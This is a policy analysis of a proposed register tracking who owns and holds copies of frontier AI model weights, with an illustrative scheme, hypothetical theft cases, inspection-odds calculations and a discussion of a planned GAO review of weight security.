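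That is a strong threat to a company that sells access to a model, but a thief who runs a copy in private has no customers to lose. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads and uses only internally. Hadfield treats open models as still too small to count as frontier models, an assumption that Kimi K3 has made outdated.

China already has an algorithm register, which held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). One part focuses on how algorithms affect users and society, and the other on the technical abilities of large models.

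A few proposals come closer to recording copies or transfers. The EU's voluntary code includes an internal register of storage locations. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, notes that developers must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage. The European Commission's powers to demand information from developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes usage reports and data centre audits, but only after governments have introduced risk assessments and better security. It also proposes a register of advanced chips, each with its own identity number.

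The model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would provide the most direct record of transfers. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could use the model elsewhere until an oversight body released a key. The body's list of released keys would be a log of approved transfers. This scheme would need a law requiring developers to use such chips.

### Support and objections

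Most of the US debate has been about broader bills, so it is hard to say how much support a register of weight copies would have. ARI, an advocacy group that wants minimum federal safety standards, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation (ARI, 2026). But a company can support federal rules and still object to listing its data centres.

The main wider bill was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups objected that it would override state laws, while Republicans said regulation could undermine innovation. Two technology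 trade groups praised the draft for renewing a law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without legal liability. That suggests companies are more willing to share information when they get legal protection.

Developers have good reason to worry about sharing data with a register, because an entry could describe a model's architecture, training data and weaknesses, which are among their most valuable secrets. McKernon and colleagues answer that the register should ask mainly for information the developer already has and keep it confidential. Hadfield compares this to a tax office, which sees a company's accounts without publishing them. Neither answer does much to stop someone from stealing the information from the government.

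Registration could also turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues rule out licensing requirements, but a government that can suspend a model's registration can stop its sale, which has much the same effect as withdrawing a licence. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar objection when the White House was considering government review of new models, saying the plan amounted to "effectively requiring government sign-off before release". A scheme without the power to suspend registrations would avoid this objection but would have to rely on fines for enforcement.

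Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an alternative in which private bodies, authorised by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This gives honest companies a reason to join, but the scheme would produce a poor list of who holds weights, because anyone with something to hide could stay out.

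According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran put incident reporting into a separate bill because a narrower bill might attract more support from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477* (2026) records that he introduced it on 25 June and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### An example scheme

The scheme below is an illustration. No government has adopted or proposed all of it, but many of its parts come from existing laws or bills.

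| Part | Rule in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, and every organisation that stores a usable copy or holds the keys to one | New York law for developers. The duty on holders is invented, but the 2023 executive order had a similar rule for computing clusters |
| Threshold | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until an open model is at least as capable | New York law for the number. The end point is adapted from the EU's voluntary code |
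| Owners | Anyone with at least 5 per cent of the developer, or with control by other means | New York law for the percentage. The control test is borrowed from ownership registers |
| Copies | Each holder, site, key holder and licence, with a digest of each version delivered | The EU code has an internal list of sites. The rest is invented |
| Updates | Before a planned transfer, within 7 days of any other change, and within 72 hours of a suspected theft | The FRONTIER Act, a bill, has the 72 hours. The rest is invented |
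| Confidentiality | Exempt from public disclosure | Moran's bill, for incident reports |
| Audit | Eight random site visits a year, and a power to demand records | Moran's bill has the power to demand records. The visits are invented |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day | Moran's bill, for failures to report incidents |

The scheme counts sites because cloud companies create and delete copies too often for officials to follow. Baycloud would report that it holds Tern's model at three data centres, and would tell the office before sending it to a fourth. It would keep its own log of the machines inside each building for inspectors to read.

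Holders report separately so that officials can compare two accounts of the same transfer. If Tern reports sending a copy to the ministry and the ministry reports nothing, one of them has made a mistake or is hiding something.

Officials would need to stop tracking a model at some point, such as when open models catch up with it. At the current gap between closed and open models, a typical model would leave the register about four months after its release. A developer that kept its best model for internal use would have to report it for longer. The office would still keep old entries for several years, because a theft may be discovered long afterwards.

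The penalty is much higher than New York's $1,000 a day. A company that broke the rules for a year could owe $730 million, more than the annual revenue of the smallest companies New York covers. The example scheme would also give honest reports of theft the same legal protection that Moran's bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives to incident reports.

### Six cases

The table does not list "prevents" for any case, because the scheme collects information and gives nobody the power to block a sale or transfer. The risk of being found out might still deter some people.

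| Case | What the scheme would do |
|---|---|
| Lind sells the controlling stake behind Tern to a foreign fund | Detect it |
| Varga, the hidden investor, holds a stake through nominees | Sometimes detect it, and help reconstruct it later |
| The ministry keeps a copy after its licence ends | Detect it only if the copy is at a declared site, and help reconstruct a leak |
| An administrator at Rook Security copies the weights | Occasionally detect it, and help reconstruct it |
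| A foreign intelligence service steals the weights | Almost nothing, unless the copy turns up |
| Tern publishes the weights | Nothing after the release |

Tern would know that Lind had sold, and would have to report the new owner within a week. If the government wanted to stop the sale, it would have to use its separate powers over foreign investment. The scheme would be less reliable for a sale several companies up the chain.

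Varga's eleven nominees could probably keep Varga's name out of the ownership fields, at least until an official asked where their money came from. But a hidden owner who wants the weights, and not only a share of the profits, has to get a copy. If Varga's directors told Tern to send one to a small company abroad, Tern would have to enter the transfer before making it. Even without knowing who owned the company, an official might then ask why it needed a frontier model when it had no customers.

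When its licence ended, the ministry would certify in writing that it had destroyed its copy. The office would have to take the ministry's word for it, as American staff took Ukraine's word when they recorded missiles as fired. An inspector might find a copy still running in the ministry's declared server room, but would not find one on a drive stored elsewhere. If Tern had fingerprinted the ministry's version, and the ministry had not removed the fingerprints, investigators might later be able to trace a leak to the ministry.

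The Rook administrator could bypass the log of planned transfers by using a portable drive. But if the weights appeared for sale six months later, investigators would have a dated list of every organisation that held a copy or a key.

A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would not file a report, and Tern might never notice the theft. Better security would do more against such theft than better reporting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an early version of a data-centre standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. A register could require each site to state which security standard it meets, and inspectors could then check the statement. This would help prevent theft only if the office could refuse or fine sites that fell short.

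Once Tern published its weights, officials could no longer list the holders. They could not rely on the licence to restrict use either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that Meta's open models were allegedly used for military purposes even though their licence prohibited it. The paper recommends that developers give the most dangerous models only to verified researchers, so that officials could still list the holders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, and that governments should therefore regulate the hardware. Regulating hardware is easier for training models than for running them, because running them takes far fewer chips.

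### What eight inspections a year could find

Suppose developers and holders have declared 40 sites, and inspectors visit eight of them each year, chosen at random. A declared site that is breaking the rules has a 20 per cent chance (8/40) of a visit in any one year. Over five years, the chance of at least one visit is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. An undeclared site has no chance of a visit, however many inspectors the office hires, because they choose only from declared sites.

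Inspectors can miss a breach at a site they visit. If they notice only half of the breaches at those sites, the chance of finding this one falls to 10 per cent in a year and about 41 per cent over five years.

Random visits are more likely to find a breach when it is common. If five of the 40 sites let administrators export the weights without a second person's approval, inspectors have about a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those five in the first year. They could then ask the other sites about the same fault.

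Inspectors are much less likely to catch a brief breach than a long one. A site that keeps an unauthorised copy for one month has about a one in sixty chance of a visit during that month. Copying the files to a portable drive may take less than an hour, so an inspector would have to find the theft in the logs afterwards. Visits are therefore better suited to checking lasting conditions, such as whether the logs exist, whether anyone reads them and whether the machines match the declaration.

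The office could visit the sites in a fixed order, which would guarantee each one an inspection every five years, but operators would then know that no inspection would come for four years after each visit. It might work best to choose most visits at random and require that no site go more than six years without one.

Officials would have to look for undeclared sites in other ways. A copy at an undeclared site usually came from a declared one, so an unexplained transfer in Tern's logs might lead to it. A comparison of Tern's report with Baycloud's might show a missing building, and an employee might come forward. Large training sites are easier to spot because they use a great deal of electricity, but a site that only ran a stolen copy would be hard to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may become able to train frontier models on chips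 spread over many places, and that developers who can hide their hardware can escape the rules.

### The register as a target

A complete register would be useful to a thief. Even if Tern protected its own data centre very well, the thief could search the list for a small licensee with poor security, or learn that a contractor called Rook Security holds the keys. An intelligence service probably knows where the big data centres are, but it is less likely to know every licensee and contractor.

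Governments have lost confidential records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, announced that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A legal exemption from public disclosure, like the one in Moran's bill, prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining the information through records requests but does not protect it from hackers.

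Each additional person who reads the reports also adds risk. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders of each incident report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing and otherwise within 30 days. A register of sites would need stricter limits on access, since members of Congress rarely need the address of a server room.

The office could reduce the risk by not holding the full list. Tern would keep the details and file only the number of entries and a digest of the list. If an inspector drew number 17, Tern would reveal that entry and use a few intermediate digests to show that it was on the list when the digest was filed. Each entry would need to include a long random number, because otherwise a thief who stole the digests could hash the address of every known data centre until one matched.

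But officials could no longer compare Tern's report with Baycloud's without asking both companies for the entries. After a theft, they would depend on Tern to open the list, and Tern might be a suspect. A sealed copy held by a court or another agency would solve this. That copy would be another target, though it would not be connected to the internet.

### Staff, small firms and foreign holders

The office would not need many people. If each visit took four inspectors three weeks, including preparation and writing up, eight visits would take 96 person-weeks, or about two full-time jobs. Thirty developers could have at most 600 direct shareholders above the five per cent line, and if officials spent two days a year on each, that would take another five or six people. These are rough guesses, and they leave out the staff who would read the updates.

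Recruiting qualified inspectors would be harder than funding the positions. An inspector has to understand server logs, encryption and company law, and hold a security clearance for places like Los Alamos. AI companies pay such people very well. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts above the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

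Small developers would mostly escape the scheme, because few of them can afford 10^26 operations of training. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument for their bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports Representative Scott Franklin's view that not every developer should face the same rules. The U.S. House bill would also require outside assessments of safety measures at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the rules, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

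The duty on holders is harder on small firms. A regional cloud company with one customer who wants a frontier model would have to file reports and prepare for inspectors. Tern could fill in the form for such a host, which would then only need to confirm it. That would save work, but comparing the two accounts would be a weaker check because they would no longer be independent.

The office has no authority over holders abroad. Tern could write reporting and inspection duties into its contracts with foreign hosts, and refuse to deliver a copy to anyone who would not sign. A foreign defence ministry might sign a promise to report but would probably not let American inspectors in. A developer such as Moonshot AI has no such contract with Tern and no duty to the office. Hadfield's rule for buyers would give foreign developers a reason to register, because they would otherwise lose American customers.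 It would not affect developers that sell only outside the United States.

### The planned GAO review

Congress has considered a smaller exercise that would test whether auditors can do this work. Section 321 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Government Accountability Office (GAO) one year from enactment to report on the physical and digital measures that protect the weights of highly capable models, and on whether those measures are good enough to prevent theft. The same report would also have to cover the security of open-source software, itself a large subject.

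No law requires the review yet. The June text was a discussion draft, released for comment before formal introduction (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July the sponsors split part of it off as the separate FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), which the House referred to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. But GAO also does reviews at the request of congressional committees, so a committee chair could ask for this one without a new law.

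GAO would have the same difficulty getting inside private companies as an office running the example scheme. Section 321 gives GAO no right to enter a data centre and no extra money. Developers could hand over their written policies and decline a visit, leaving GAO to judge documents, as outside reviewers of the developers' safety frameworks mostly do already.

If GAO did get access, its report would show how many weeks of work one site takes, how many companies refused, and whether cloud hosts and government laboratories cooperated as readily as developers. GAO could also ask each developer how many organisations hold its best model and record how long it takes to answer, although section 321 does not require this.
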